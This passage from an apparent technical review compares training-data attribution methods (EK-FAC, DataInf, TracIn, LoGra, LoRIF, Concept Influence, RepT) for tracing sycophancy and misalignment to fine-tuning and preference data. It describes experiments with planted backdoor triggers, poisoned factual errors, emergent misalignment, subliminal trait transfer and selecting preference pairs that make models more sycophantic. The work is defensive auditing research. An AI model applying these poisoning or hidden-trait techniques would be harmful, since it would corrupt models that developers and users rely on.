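$$G_{\text{layer}} \approx A \otimes S, \qquad (A \otimes S)^{-1} = A^{-1} \otimes S^{-1}$$

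$A$ holds the average product of each pair of inputs, and $S$ holds the same averages for the output gradients. The Kronecker product $\otimes$ multiplies each entry of one table by the entire other table. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full curvature table would have 280 trillion entries, while $A$ and $S$ together have 34 million.

EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version, takes its main directions from $A$ and $S$ but measures the curvature along each direction separately. This requires storing one extra number per weight. Applying the inverse to a query's gradient takes about as much work as computing a gradient. The method ignores all interactions between layers and still requires a gradient for every pair.

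EK-FAC also measures curvature with labels drawn from the model's own predictions instead of the recorded ones. With drawn labels, the average curvature of a preference pair has the correct factor, $\sigma(m)\sigma(-m)$. Several methods that need less compute use the recorded labels, which give $\sigma(-m)^2$ instead. This understates the curvature of pairs the model has learned and overstates it for pairs the model ranks opposite to their recorded label. In the worked example, using the recorded labels would lower the flipped pair's score from 0.463 to 0.384, further below the true effect of 0.704.

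The drawback of EK-FAC is that it is slow. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) notes that fitting the approximation takes a lot of computation up front, which is worthwhile only if the investigator wants enough scores. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) timed EK-FAC on GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, with 233,000 training sequences. Fitting took 7 hours. Scoring 487 queries took another 20 hours because EK-FAC had to recompute the training gradients. Leaving out some layers helps a little. In a very small model tested in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025), skipping the attention layers cut scoring time from 3.6 to 2.6 seconds, but fitting still took over an hour.

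DataInf, the method that Min and colleagues built on, avoids fitting altogether. If the Hessian is an average over pairs, inverting that average is hard, but inverting the contribution of a single pair is easy. DataInf therefore inverts each pair's contribution and averages the results:

$$H^{-1} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\lambda I + v_i v_i^\top\big)^{-1} = \frac{1}{n\lambda}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(I - \frac{v_i v_i^\top}{\lambda + v_i^\top v_i}\right)$$

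Here $v_i$ is the gradient of pair $i$, $n$ the number of pairs, $\lambda$ the damping and $I$ the identity matrix. The right-hand side reduces to dot products between gradients, so DataInf never builds a curvature table.

DataInf averages the inverses of the pairs' curvatures, whereas the exact calculation inverts their average, which gives a different result. If two pairs have curvatures of 1 and 3 in the same direction, the correct inverse is 0.5, but DataInf's is 0.67. The size of this error varies from one direction to another, so it can change both the scores and the ranking of pairs. Min and colleagues note that the worst-case bound on the error grows with the square of the number of parameters in each layer. Doubling the width of a square layer quadruples its parameters, which makes the bound 16 times as large. The actual error may be much smaller, but nobody can check it on a large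 model, because that would require the exact calculation.

### Leaving the curvature out

A simpler approach is to follow the training steps. A step on pair $z$ moves the parameters a short way against the pair's gradient, which changes the query by an amount proportional to the dot product of the two gradients. TracIn adds up these changes over checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training:

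$$s_{\text{TracIn}}(z) = -\sum_t \eta_t\,\nabla f(\theta_t)^\top\,\nabla\ell_z(\theta_t)$$

where $\theta_t$ are the parameters at checkpoint $t$ and $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps. There is nothing to fit or invert. But TracIn doesn't account for the way the other pairs respond to a change, so it can miss indirect effects like that of the length pair in the earlier example.

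LESS adapts this idea to Adam, the optimizer used in most language-model training. Adam rescales the update to each parameter using a running record of past gradients. LESS compares the direction of a training example's Adam update with the direction of the query's gradient, ignoring their lengths. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes the original purpose of LESS as choosing instruction-tuning data that resembles a small target set. Its scores are therefore suited to ranking examples, not to predicting how much removing one would change the result on a query.

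Many investigators use an even simpler version, which compares gradients only at the final checkpoint. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) ran EK-FAC on a 7-billion-parameter model, then used the cosine similarity between gradients for ten other models of up to 14 billion parameters because it was much faster. Probes that score text by the model's activations are faster still, by a factor of more than 20 according to *Concept Influence*.

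### Shrinking the gradients

Random projection makes gradients small enough to store. It multiplies each gradient by a fixed random matrix to produce a much shorter vector, and dot products between the short vectors approximate those between the originals. TRAK, an attribution method from 2023, uses this technique and computes the curvature in the smaller space. The investigator makes one pass over the training data, saves the results, and reads them from disk to answer each new query.

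For a large model, the random matrix itself takes up too much memory. Choe and colleagues calculate that reducing 8 billion entries to about 4,000 would require a 128-terabyte matrix. Their method, LoGra, uses the same structure as K-FAC. It projects a layer's inputs and output gradients separately, then multiplies the two short results, so it never computes the full gradient. Its projection matrices take up about 1 GB. In a test on Llama 3 8B with a billion tokens of training data, LoGra had up to 6,500 times the throughput of EK-FAC.

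LoGra discards whatever part of the gradient lies outside the projection. A larger projection keeps more of the gradient but makes the stored vectors and curvature tables larger. LoRIF, the method of Li, Le and colleagues, compresses the projected gradients a second time. If a layer's projected gradient is a table of 32 by 32 numbers, LoRIF can approximate it as the product of two lists of 32, which reduces 1,024 numbers to 64. It also keeps only the strongest directions of curvature.

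This second compression is crude. In OLMo 3 7B, the two lists capture only 31 to 39 percent of the squared size of a projected gradient. Li, Le and colleagues accept this loss because the compression lets them store a much larger projection in the same space, which improved their results more than storing a small one accurately. They tested the method on text the model learned to imitate, but the gradient of a preference pair combines two responses with opposite signs, so two lists might capture even less of it.

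Another way to shrink gradients is to compute them for only a small set of weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original model and trains an adapter. For each chosen layer, the adapter has two thin matrices whose product is added to the layer's weights. With a rank of 16, the adapter for a 4,096-by-4,096 layer has about 131,000 parameters, compared with 16.8 million in the layer itself.

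If the developers trained the model with LoRA, the adapter's gradient covers every weight they trained, so using it alone loses nothing. If they tuned all the weights, an investigator would first have to train an adapter on the same pairs. The scores would then explain the behavior of the adapted model, which may have learned the misbehavior from different pairs than the original model did. *Influcoder* (2026) trains a small text encoder to reproduce the rankings that adapter gradients give.

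Min and colleagues combined DataInf with an adapter and compression for a reward model based on Llama 3 8B. The adapter alone reduced each gradient to 42 million entries, or 160 MB. They then shuffled the entries, multiplied them by random weights and added them up in equal-sized bins, which left 65,000 entries, or 256 KB. The gradients of 100,000 pairs then take up 26 GB, compared with 16 TB before compression. The 378,000 pairs from the opening calculation would need 97 GB.

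Compressing the gradients of 100,000 pairs took 11.1 hours, and scoring the pairs against 1,000 validation examples took another 92 seconds. DataInf without compression took 28.8 hours. It has to compute every gradient twice, once to combine the query with the curvature and again to score each pair, because the uncompressed gradients take too much space to store. For a second query, DataInf would have to repeat both passes, while the compressed version would need only the new query's gradient and another minute or two of scoring.

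### The largest runs

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* used EK-FAC on models of up to 52 billion parameters and was the reference point for several years. Li, Le and colleagues have since scored all 3.8 million SFT examples of the open model Apertus-70B. They describe the result as the first reusable attribution index at that scale, meaning that new queries do not require recomputing the training gradients. They also indexed the 2.2 million SFT examples of OLMo 3 7B. The table lists the resources required by LoGra and by LoRIF with a smaller and a larger projection.

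| Model | Method | Preprocessing | Stored gradients | Time for 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | LoGra | 68 hours | 1,639 GiB | 782 s |
| OLMo 3 7B | LoRIF, smaller | 68 hours | 81 GiB | 36 s |
| OLMo 3 7B | LoRIF, larger | 72 hours | 647 GiB | 470 s |
| Apertus-70B | LoGra | 180 hours | 1,815 GiB | 1,088 s |
| Apertus-70B | LoRIF, smaller | 186 hours | 334 GiB | 223 s |
| Apertus-70B | LoRIF, larger | 200 hours | 1,335 GiB | 844 s |

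The OLMo runs used one Nvidia H200 chip, and preprocessing for Apertus used two. To save time, the researchers cut off each example after 1,024 tokens for OLMo and 512 for Apertus. The calculation could therefore miss flattery that appears only near the end of a long response.

*dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ran gradient similarity, K-FAC and EK-FAC on models of up to 110 billion parameters, using four H200 GPUs. This was a speed test with only 512 training sequences and four queries. It shows that the calculation fits on the hardware, while the Apertus run covered a whole training set. Both runs used ordinary text, so neither tested preference pairs at that scale.

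Investigators no longer have to write this code themselves. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) released *Bergson*, an open-source library that can either store gradients for later use or score a dataset against fixed queries in a single pass, saving only the scores. It also supports adapters. Bergson can turn a judge model's ratings of how strongly each of several responses shows a behavior into a query, which helps with behaviors such as flattery that have no natural loss function.

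Liu and colleagues' own library, dattri-LLM, records gradients while an existing training program runs, without changes to the program. A developer could use it to build an attribution index during preference training instead of running a separate pass. In their tests, it was on average 3.2 times as fast as the fastest competing library. Part of its speed advantage over Bergson on EK-FAC came from using projected gradients, while Bergson used full-sized curvature tables.

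### Computation, storage and training records

Computation is no longer the main obstacle for preference data. At the speed of the OLMo run, one H200 could process the 520,000 responses in OLMo 3's 260,000 preference pairs in about 16 hours. For a 110-billion-parameter model, processing them would take about 26 hours on four H200s at the speed Liu and colleagues measured for EK-FAC, if each response and its prompt fit into 512 tokens. These estimates leave out the retraining test. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that a fair comparison with less demanding ways of choosing data has to count indexing, scoring, test runs and the time people spend inspecting examples.

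How much storage an investigator needs depends on the number of queries. A single well-defined query needs almost none, because each gradient can be scored as soon as it is calculated. An audit usually raises new questions along the way, which makes an index worth the space. But more elaborate compression saves time only after many queries. On Apertus-70B, the smaller LoRIF index took 6 hours longer to build than LoGra's and made up that time after about 25 batches of 1,000 queries. The larger LoRIF index needed about 295 batches.

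Missing training records are harder to deal with, because extra hardware cannot replace them. EK-FAC, DataInf and LoGra need the fewest records, working from the final weights and the training data. For RLHF, these are the weights of the reward model, which developers may not release along with the policy. For DPO, the investigator also needs the reference model to calculate each pair's margin.

TracIn uses intermediate checkpoints, which can reveal mistakes that are hard to detect in the final model because it has learned them well and their gradients have shrunk. Matlin and colleagues make a similar point about pretraining in general, where the path of training contains information that the final checkpoint does not preserve. In DPO, the reference model is the first checkpoint, so an investigator who has it can compare gradients there too without any extra records.

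LESS requires the two running averages that Adam keeps for each parameter, recorded when the model trained on each example or at least at the saved checkpoints. At four bytes per number, they take up 64 GB for an 8-billion-parameter model. Developers often delete the files containing them once training ends. Liu and colleagues explain that stored projections cannot replace the averages, because Adam rescales each parameter separately and a random projection mixes the parameters.

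The most demanding method is MAGIC, which computes the exact effect of a small change in an example's weight on one particular training run. According to *MathaMAGICal* (2026), MAGIC fixes the starting parameters and the order of the data, so that the result depends only on the weights of the examples, and then works backward through every training step. The original version saves very few intermediate states of the model but repeats many training steps to recover the others. Quirke and colleagues added a version that needs less computation but saves more states, roughly the square root of the number of steps, or about 50 for a run of 2,500 steps. Each state of an 8-billion-parameter model takes up 96 GB, including the values the Adam optimizer stores, so the total is nearly 5 terabytes. SOURCE, an approximation that needs less computation, divides training into a few segments and treats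 the gradients and curvature as constant within each.

Outside investigators rarely have the states that MAGIC needs, so they would have to repeat the preference training. Because the scores would apply to the repeated run, the investigators would first have to check that the new model misbehaves in the same way as the original.

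## Attribution from activations instead of gradients

Some methods work with activations, which lets them avoid most gradients instead of compressing them. An activation is the vector a model computes at one layer while it processes text, and in a 7-billion-parameter model it has only a few thousand entries. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, argue that activations also give a clearer signal. Training on one example changes billions of weights by tiny amounts, so the example's effect is hard to separate from noise. No single weight stands for anything a person would recognize, whereas some directions in activation space seem to correspond to traits such as sycophancy.

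Gradients also depend heavily on response length. In the tests by Li, Zhao and colleagues, where the loss was an average over tokens, shorter responses tended to have larger gradients. A method that uses dot products may therefore rank an example highly just because it is short. DPO does not average over tokens, so its bias can favor long responses.

Another complaint is that a query made from a single text tends to retrieve examples that share its wording. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a version of Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on extreme political opinions. Asked about revenge, the model recommended using a weapon and also mentioned identity verification, privacy and free speech laws. With this answer as the query, the influence function gave the most weight to groups of training examples about legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences. The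 researchers had formed the groups with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many features, each tending to respond to one subject. When they used a direction for "evil" as the query instead, the top groups were about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

### Concept Influence and its shortcuts

Concept Influence keeps the influence function but changes the query. It starts from a vector $v$ that stands for a concept at one layer. A common way to find such a vector is to average the activations for responses that show a trait and subtract the average for responses that don't. The query is the activation of the concept on a test text $q$:

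$$f_v(\theta) = v^\top a(q;\theta)$$

where $a(q;\theta)$ is the model's activation at that layer. With the sign convention used so far, the score of a training example $z$ is

$$s_v(z) = -\,\nabla f_v^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_z$$

For the test texts, Kowal and colleagues used the fine-tuned model's responses that a judge model had rated highest for the trait.

The query gives an example no credit for its effect on layers after the one where the vector is placed, which is layer 20 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B. Activations at that layer depend only on the weights up to it, and EK-FAC treats each layer separately.

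*Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (Konz, Godfrey and colleagues, 2023) used TRAK to find the images that taught a classifier the concept of a snake. Removing the 10,000 highest-scoring images and retraining did not make the concept harder to detect with a probe. But a model can represent a concept without acting on it. A language model probably represents the concept of flattery before preference training begins, so an investigator needs to measure how strongly the concept is active in the model's responses.

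Concept Influence is as slow as an ordinary influence function, because it still needs a parameter gradient for every example. Kowal and colleagues therefore derive cheaper scores from it. Let $J_x$ be the table of derivatives of the activation with respect to the parameters when the model processes text $x$, and let $g_z$ be the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activation. The chain rule gives

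$$\nabla f_v = J_q^\top v, \qquad \nabla\ell_z = J_z^\top g_z, \qquad s_v(z) = -\,v^\top J_q\,H^{-1}J_z^\top g_z$$

The first shortcut replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix, leaving

$$s_v(z) \approx -\,v^\top M\,g_z, \qquad M = J_q J_z^\top$$

This discards the curvature, and with it indirect effects like that of the length pair in the earlier example.

The matrix $M$ describes how a weight update prompted by the training text carries over to the activation on the test text. The second shortcut replaces $M$ with the identity as well:

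$$s_v(z) \approx -\,v^\top g_z$$

The formula no longer includes the test text. This amounts to assuming that whatever the model learns from an example in one context carries over fully to every other. An example that teaches the model to flatter only after a trigger phrase could score as high as one that teaches it to flatter in every context.

The vector $-g_z$ is the direction in which the activation would have to move to make the training response more likely. A further shortcut estimates it by comparing the activation on the training response $y$ with the activation on the response $y'$ that the current model gives to the same prompt:

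$$s_{\text{PD}}(z) = v^\top\big[a(x,y) - a(x,y')\big]$$

This is the projection difference. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced it in 2025 in their work on persona vectors, which are activation directions for character traits. It no longer measures the gradient of the loss. Two responses can differ in many ways that have little to do with the gradient, so Kowal and colleagues present this step as approximate.

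The simplest score, the vector filter, is the dot product $v^\top a(x,y)$, which leaves out the model's own response. It doesn't measure whether training on the example would change anything. If the model already flatters users, another flattering response scores highly even though the model has little left to learn from it.

| Method | Score | Seconds per 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | $-\nabla f^\top H^{-1}\nabla\ell_z$ | 1,161 |
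| Concept Influence | $-\nabla f_v^\top H^{-1}\nabla\ell_z$ | 1,170 |
| Projection difference | $v^\top[a(x,y)-a(x,y')]$ | 142 |
| Vector filter | $v^\top a(x,y)$ | 57 |

The times for the two gradient methods exclude fitting the Hessian approximation, and including it would widen the gap. Most of the projection difference's time goes to generating responses. However, the researchers ran the gradient methods on one example at a time, without the compression described in the previous section. At 57 seconds per 1,000 responses, the vector filter would need about 8 hours for the 520,000 responses in OLMo 3's preference pairs, compared with the earlier estimate of 16 hours for compressed gradients. The hardware and text lengths may differ, but its speed advantage over a well-built gradient index is probably much smaller than a factor of 20.

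Kowal and colleagues derived these scores for SFT examples, but similar steps work for a preference pair. The DPO gradient contains the difference between two responses, so the model's own response cancels:

$$s(z) \approx \beta\,\sigma(-m)\;v^\top\big[a(x,y_c) - a(x,y_r)\big]$$

The investigator therefore doesn't have to generate any text. Goodfire's probe-based method also compares the activations of the two responses in a pair.

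Each simplification can change the ranking. Suppose the responses in one pair measure 3.0 (chosen) and 2.9 (rejected) along $v$, and those in another measure 1.0 and −1.0. A vector filter on the chosen responses ranks the first pair higher. Taking the difference within each pair ranks the second higher, by 2.0 to 0.1. But if the model has already learned the second pair with a margin of $m = 4$, while the first has a margin of zero, multiplying the differences by $\sigma(-m)$ gives 0.05 for the first pair and 0.036 for the second, so the first ranks higher again.

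### Filtering and retraining with concept directions

Kowal and colleagues tested the scores on four SFT datasets, each half benign and half misaligned. The misaligned halves contained extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code, and math solutions with mistakes. Training on such narrow data can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model also misbehaves in unrelated conversations. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on each dataset, removed the examples with the highest or lowest scores, and trained again. A judge model rated the models' answers for "evil" from 0 to 100.

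Concept Influence gave the best results on all four datasets. The two scores that take less compute did better than influence functions on opinions and medical advice, where misaligned examples resemble the behavior in the test. They did much worse on math mistakes, where the vector filter sometimes failed entirely. Wrong sums don't look evil, so their dot product with an "evil" direction does little to identify them.

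The rankings also identified examples with unusually strong effects. Training on the full insecure-code dataset gave an evil score of about 1, while training on the subset with the highest influence scores gave about 10. This agrees with the finding that some misaligned examples affect a model much more than others.

For sycophancy, the projection difference was the best method on opinions and medical advice. The researchers suggest this was because Qwen2.5-7B was already somewhat sycophantic, so comparing with its own responses helped find the examples that would make it more so. On Llama 3.1 8B, influence functions did worse than the methods based on concept vectors for both traits.

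Half of the examples in these tests were misaligned, whereas in a real audit, an auditor might be looking for a few hundred pairs among hundreds of thousands. Kowal and colleagues therefore also used OpenAssistant Conversations, a dataset written by volunteers in which 2 to 3 percent of the material is toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5 percent of examples that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score, with an evil score of 0.8. The simplest method did best here, but the evil scores differed by less than 2 points out of 100.

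All of these methods depend on what the direction measures. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) reports that persona vectors may be partly entangled with refusal. An investigator who ranks pairs with a "sycophancy" vector may therefore retrieve some pairs because of how they handle harmful requests. The investigator can easily check for this by reading the top pairs to see whether they have something else in common.

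### Representation gradient tracing

Representation gradient tracing (RepT), the method that Li, Zhao and colleagues propose, does not need a concept direction. It builds a signature for each training example, and for the bad response under investigation, by joining two vectors from the same layer:

$$h(z) = \big[\,a_{\text{last prompt token}}\,,\;\; g_{\text{first response token}}\,\big]$$

The first vector is the activation at the end of the prompt, which should summarize the request. The second is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation at the start of the response, which indicates how the activation would have to change to produce that response. The influence score is the cosine similarity between two signatures, so it compares only their directions.

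The researchers choose the layer by measuring how similar the activations in neighboring layers are. They take the layer where the similarity is lowest, on the theory that the model does the most task-specific work there. If there is no clear minimum, they use the last layer.

They tested RepT on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three kinds of planted data. The first dataset had 250 harmful examples among 5,000. In the second, 5 percent of the 5,000 examples had the trigger "TY" in the prompt and a response with altered sentiment. The third had 100 factual errors among 1,000 examples, such as replacing silver's symbol, Ag, with Na.

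Of the 100 examples that RepT ranked highest, 98 to 100 were harmful in the first test, and nearly all were poisoned in the trigger test. For the factual errors, the number was 88 to 98. The gradient methods did much worse. In the trigger test, at most 10 of their top 100 were poisoned, compared with the 5 expected from random selection.

RepT's speed advantage over LESS depends on how the developers trained the model. For a version of Llama 2 70B trained with an adapter, RepT took 4.97 hours and LESS took 4.76 hours. RepT was more precise: 98.5 percent of its top 100 examples were harmful, compared with 38 percent for LESS. For a 7-billion-parameter model with all its weights tuned, RepT took 26 minutes and LESS took 140 hours. Standard influence functions ran out of memory in both cases.

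The precision figures measure how well RepT finds planted examples, not how much the behavior would change if those examples were removed. The planted examples also had a lot in common at the positions where RepT takes activations. A trigger at the start of a prompt can change the activation at the end of the prompt, and harmful requests already produce different activations from ordinary ones before the response begins.

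Preference pairs would be harder to handle because both responses follow the same prompt, which makes the first half of their signatures identical. If the method uses the last layer, the second half reflects only the prediction of the next token, so flattery in a response's fourth sentence would not affect it. Averaging over all tokens is not a simple fix, because Li, Zhao and colleagues found that it made the results worse.

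### Having a language model read the data

The main black-box alternative is a language model judge that reads every example and rates how strongly it shows a behavior. The judge needs a written description of the behavior but no access to the tuned model. It can consider the whole exchange, so it can recognize praise that is flattery only because the user's poem is bad. It can also directly compare the two responses in a preference pair. When Rosser and Lee mixed misaligned examples into benign data, a judge was the best method for finding them, followed by a probe.

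But how much an example contributes depends on which model developers train on the data, and a judge's rating doesn't reflect that. Paulo and colleagues computed influence scores for the same bad-advice examples on several models. For car advice, the rank correlation between most models was 0.3 to 0.6, and for career and educational advice it was sometimes negative. Between different random seeds of the same model, it was 0.75 to 0.85.

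Paulo and colleagues also had a judge rate the examples for wrongness, potential harm, subtlety, overconfidence and user vulnerability. Only wrongness and overconfidence correlated with the influence scores, and only moderately. Choosing training data by these ratings changed the misalignment rate less than choosing it by influence. A different rubric might work better, but they could not identify what made some examples so influential, so it is unclear what the rubric should include.

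A judge also misses anything the text does not express. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from data with no apparent connection to it, such as sequences of numbers written by another model that has the trait. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes eight new tasks where the trait was a preference for an animal. The researchers removed every reference to the trait that fixed rules or a GPT-4.1 judge could find, but the preference still passed to the model trained on the data in all eight tasks.

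### Resemblance and contribution

A judge's rating and a dot product with a concept direction both measure how closely an example resembles the behavior. An investigator wants to know the example's contribution, which is its counterfactual effect on the behavior. Examples that resemble the behavior often contribute to it, because training on flattering responses usually makes a model more flattering, but an example can do either without the other.

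In a later paper, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, explain what is missing from similarity scores. To a first approximation, the influence of example $z$ on query $q$ is

$$-\,b_q^\top\,K(q,z)\,t_z$$

Here $b_q$ gives the change in the model's output that would increase the behavior, and $t_z$ gives the change that would reduce the training loss. The matrix $K$ describes how strongly training on one text affects the output on the other. Comparing the activations of two texts measures only a version of $K$, so it ignores the label, even though a correct label and a wrong one push the model in opposite directions.

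In their experiments on an image dataset where 20 percent of the labels were wrong, activation similarity was barely better than chance at finding the errors. Its average precision was 0.216, compared with 0.198 for random selection and up to 0.602 for TracIn. For preference pairs, an investigator should therefore always subtract the rejected response's activation from the chosen one's, so that reversing the label at least reverses the sign of the score. RepT includes a gradient in its signature, so it also keeps some of the training signal.

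Li, Zhao and colleagues also planted a backdoor in Qwen3-8B that worked only when a trigger appeared in a certain context. Some harmless examples contained the same trigger in other contexts, with correct answers. Activation similarity selected these harmless examples about twice as often as random selection did. TracIn almost never selected them when the query was the score for the wrong answer, and removing the top 10 percent of examples in its ranking cut the attack's success rate from 81 percent to about 5 percent. TracIn was much less precise when the query was the loss on the whole response, so using gradients does not help much if the query is poor.

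The difference between resembling a behavior and contributing to it is even clearer when every training example shows the behavior. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on only bad career advice, which made about 45 percent of its test answers misaligned. Removing the 20 percent of examples with the highest influence scores lowered the rate to about 40 percent, and removing the lowest 20 percent raised it to almost 55 percent. Removing the examples that WildGuard, a safety classifier, rated most harmful made no significant difference.

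When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of good advice, WildGuard ranked a bad example as more harmful than a good one 99.98 percent of the time, compared with 91.7 percent for EK-FAC. But filtering with EK-FAC changed the model's behavior at least as effectively. A benchmark that only counts how many bad examples a method finds would have scored WildGuard higher.

Subliminal learning is the opposite case, where examples contribute to a behavior without resembling it. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena et al., 2026) found gradients unreliable here, although they should have an advantage because they don't depend on what the text means to a reader. The paper tested three models with three animals each. For Qwen2.5-3B and dogs, the 30 percent of examples that EK-FAC ranked highest were enough to transmit the full preference. But in three of the nine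 combinations, EK-FAC's ranking of whole examples had no detectable effect. EK-FAC worked more consistently when the researchers masked single tokens, perhaps because the signal is in a few tokens scattered across many examples.

Activations may still help trace subliminal learning. Weckbecker and colleagues cite evidence that the new model learns a direction in activation space from the old one, so an investigator could rank examples by their projection onto that direction. They caution that this ranking does not model how an example changes the weights.

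Preference data can carry hidden traits too. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes an experiment with logit-linear selection, which scores each pair as

$$w = \log\frac{p(y_c\mid x,s)}{p(y_r\mid x,s)} - \log\frac{p(y_c\mid x)}{p(y_r\mid x)}$$

where $s$ is a prompt that induces the trait and $p$ is the probability that a small language model gives to a response. The score is high if the prompt makes the model favor the chosen response more than it otherwise would. The researchers selected 25,000 of 740,000 pairs from a public dataset in this way. DPO on the selected pairs made several different models more sycophantic or more misaligned than DPO on random pairs did. An investigator could use the same score to search for suspect pairs, since it needs neither gradients nor activations.

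Some researchers don't claim that the training examples they retrieve caused the output. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) presents a model that retrieves the training examples whose internal representations are most similar to an output's, and labels the result "similarity not causation". These examples can still give an investigator useful leads.

A shortlist made with a fast activation score, to avoid running an influence function on every pair, could leave out many of the pairs that the influence function would have ranked highest. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, advise against mixing families of methods in this way. They compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned models and tested how well one method's scores predict which of two examples another method ranks higher. Accuracy was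 consistently above 75 percent only within a family, such as among gradient methods. Between gradient and activation methods, it was at most 65 percent, when guessing would give 50.

Low agreement does not show which family is right. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) found in *DATE-LM* that no method was best at all three tasks (selecting training data, filtering toxic content and tracing facts) and that simple baselines were often competitive.

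Another approach trains a similarity measure to predict contribution. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) introduces AirRep, a text encoder with 30 million parameters that learns from the measured effects of training on 10,000 subsets of data. Once trained, it is about as easy to use as any other text encoder. But the subsets contained instructions and conversations but no rejected responses, so AirRep would have to learn from new training runs before it could score preference pairs.

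## Do the scores predict what retraining shows?

When two attribution methods rank the same examples differently, the way to find out which is right is to change the data and retrain the model. Researchers grade attribution methods against retraining or known answers in several ways, and a method can do well by one measure and badly by another.

### How researchers measure accuracy

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests a method on many random subsets of the training data, often half the data each. Researchers train a model on every subset and measure the query on each model. The attribution method predicts the same outcomes by adding up the scores of the examples in each subset:

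$$\text{LDS}(f) = \rho\left(\Big(\sum_{z\in S_j} s_f(z)\Big)_{j=1}^{M},\;\Big(f(\hat\theta_{S_j})\Big)_{j=1}^{M}\right)$$

Here $S_1,\dots,S_M$ are the subsets and $\rho$ is the Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings. A method that predicts the order perfectly scores 1, and random guessing scores 0 on average. Suppose a method ranks five models from least to most flattering, but the order measured after retraining has the first and second swapped and the fourth and fifth swapped. The LDS is then 0.8.

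The LDS depends only on the order of the predicted effects, so a method can get a perfect LDS while overestimating every effect tenfold. The LDS also tests only sums of individual scores. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that data with different joint effects can produce identical individual scores. The LDS therefore can't show whether a method detects that two near-identical pairs matter only when both are removed.

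Random subsets also contain similar numbers of the examples that cause a misbehavior. If 100 of 10,000 examples cause it, a random half will usually contain between 40 and 60 of them. An auditor who removes all 100 makes a much larger change than any the LDS tests.

An approach that takes less compute is to plant bad examples, or use data in which they are already labeled, and check how highly the method ranks them. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad example ranks above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC can be high even when the top of the ranking is useless. Suppose a dataset contains 100 bad examples and 9,900 harmless ones, and 495 of the harmless ones rank above every bad example while the rest rank below. The AUC is 0.95, but the precision of the top 100, the share that are bad, is zero. Average precision, the mean of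 the precision measured at each bad example's rank, is a better measure when bad examples are rare.

The retraining test described earlier is closest to what an auditor would do. It needs a comparison with random removal, since training on less data can itself change a model. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) includes this control on GPT-2, with a different random removal order for each seed.

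Jiao and colleagues used both culprit rankings and retraining in their benchmark DATE-LM, and the two often disagree. In one test they planted false facts in the training data, for example by replacing Italy with Canada. On Llama 3.1 8B, activation similarity and gradient similarity each had a recall of about 0.63 for the relevant examples in their top 50. The researchers then removed each method's top 10 examples for every altered fact and retrained. The model still gave the false answer to 20 percent of test questions after filtering by activation similarity, but only 1 percent after filtering by gradient similarity.

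The contrast was starker on an older fact-tracing benchmark. Keyword search put 87 percent of the supporting examples in its top 50, while LESS put 4 percent there. Yet removing LESS's top 10 lowered the 8B model's rate of correct answers to 29 percent, while removing keyword search's top 10 lowered it to 39 percent. Keyword search finds texts that state a fact, but the model may have relied on other texts.

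### Random variation between training runs

Training twice on the same data with different random seeds gives two different models, so part of any measured change is noise. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) compares how much the query varies between runs on the same subset with how much its average varies between subsets. The ratio of the first variance to the second, $\lambda$, had a median of 3.43 for a small image classifier trained from scratch, so the random seed affected the outcome more than which half of the data was used. The ratio was 0.19 for BERT, an older language model fine-tuned to match questions with answers, and 0.39 for GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. The seed probably mattered less for the language models because every run started from the same pretrained weights.

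Noise lowers the LDS of even a perfect method. If researchers average the results of $R$ training runs per subset, the correlation they measure is

$$\rho_R = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation without noise. The formula is exact for ordinary correlation and close for Spearman's. For the image classifier, a perfect method would score 0.48 with one run per subset, 0.77 with five, and 0.92 with twenty. For GPT-2 it would score 0.85 with one run and 0.96 with five. In Vary and colleagues' test on GPT-2, EK-FAC scores averaged over ten models reached an LDS of 0.46 with five runs per subset. Noise accounts for little of that shortfall, so EK-FAC's own errors must account for most of it.

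Two runs per subset are enough to estimate the noise and correct for it. With this correction, Vary and colleagues reproduced the usual five-run LDS using between a fifth and half as many training runs. A second correction, for the bias from having few subsets, made 32 subsets as informative as 96 on the image task. These savings are largest when researchers average over many queries, as in the image test, which had 2,000. An auditor who cares about one behavior would need more subsets.

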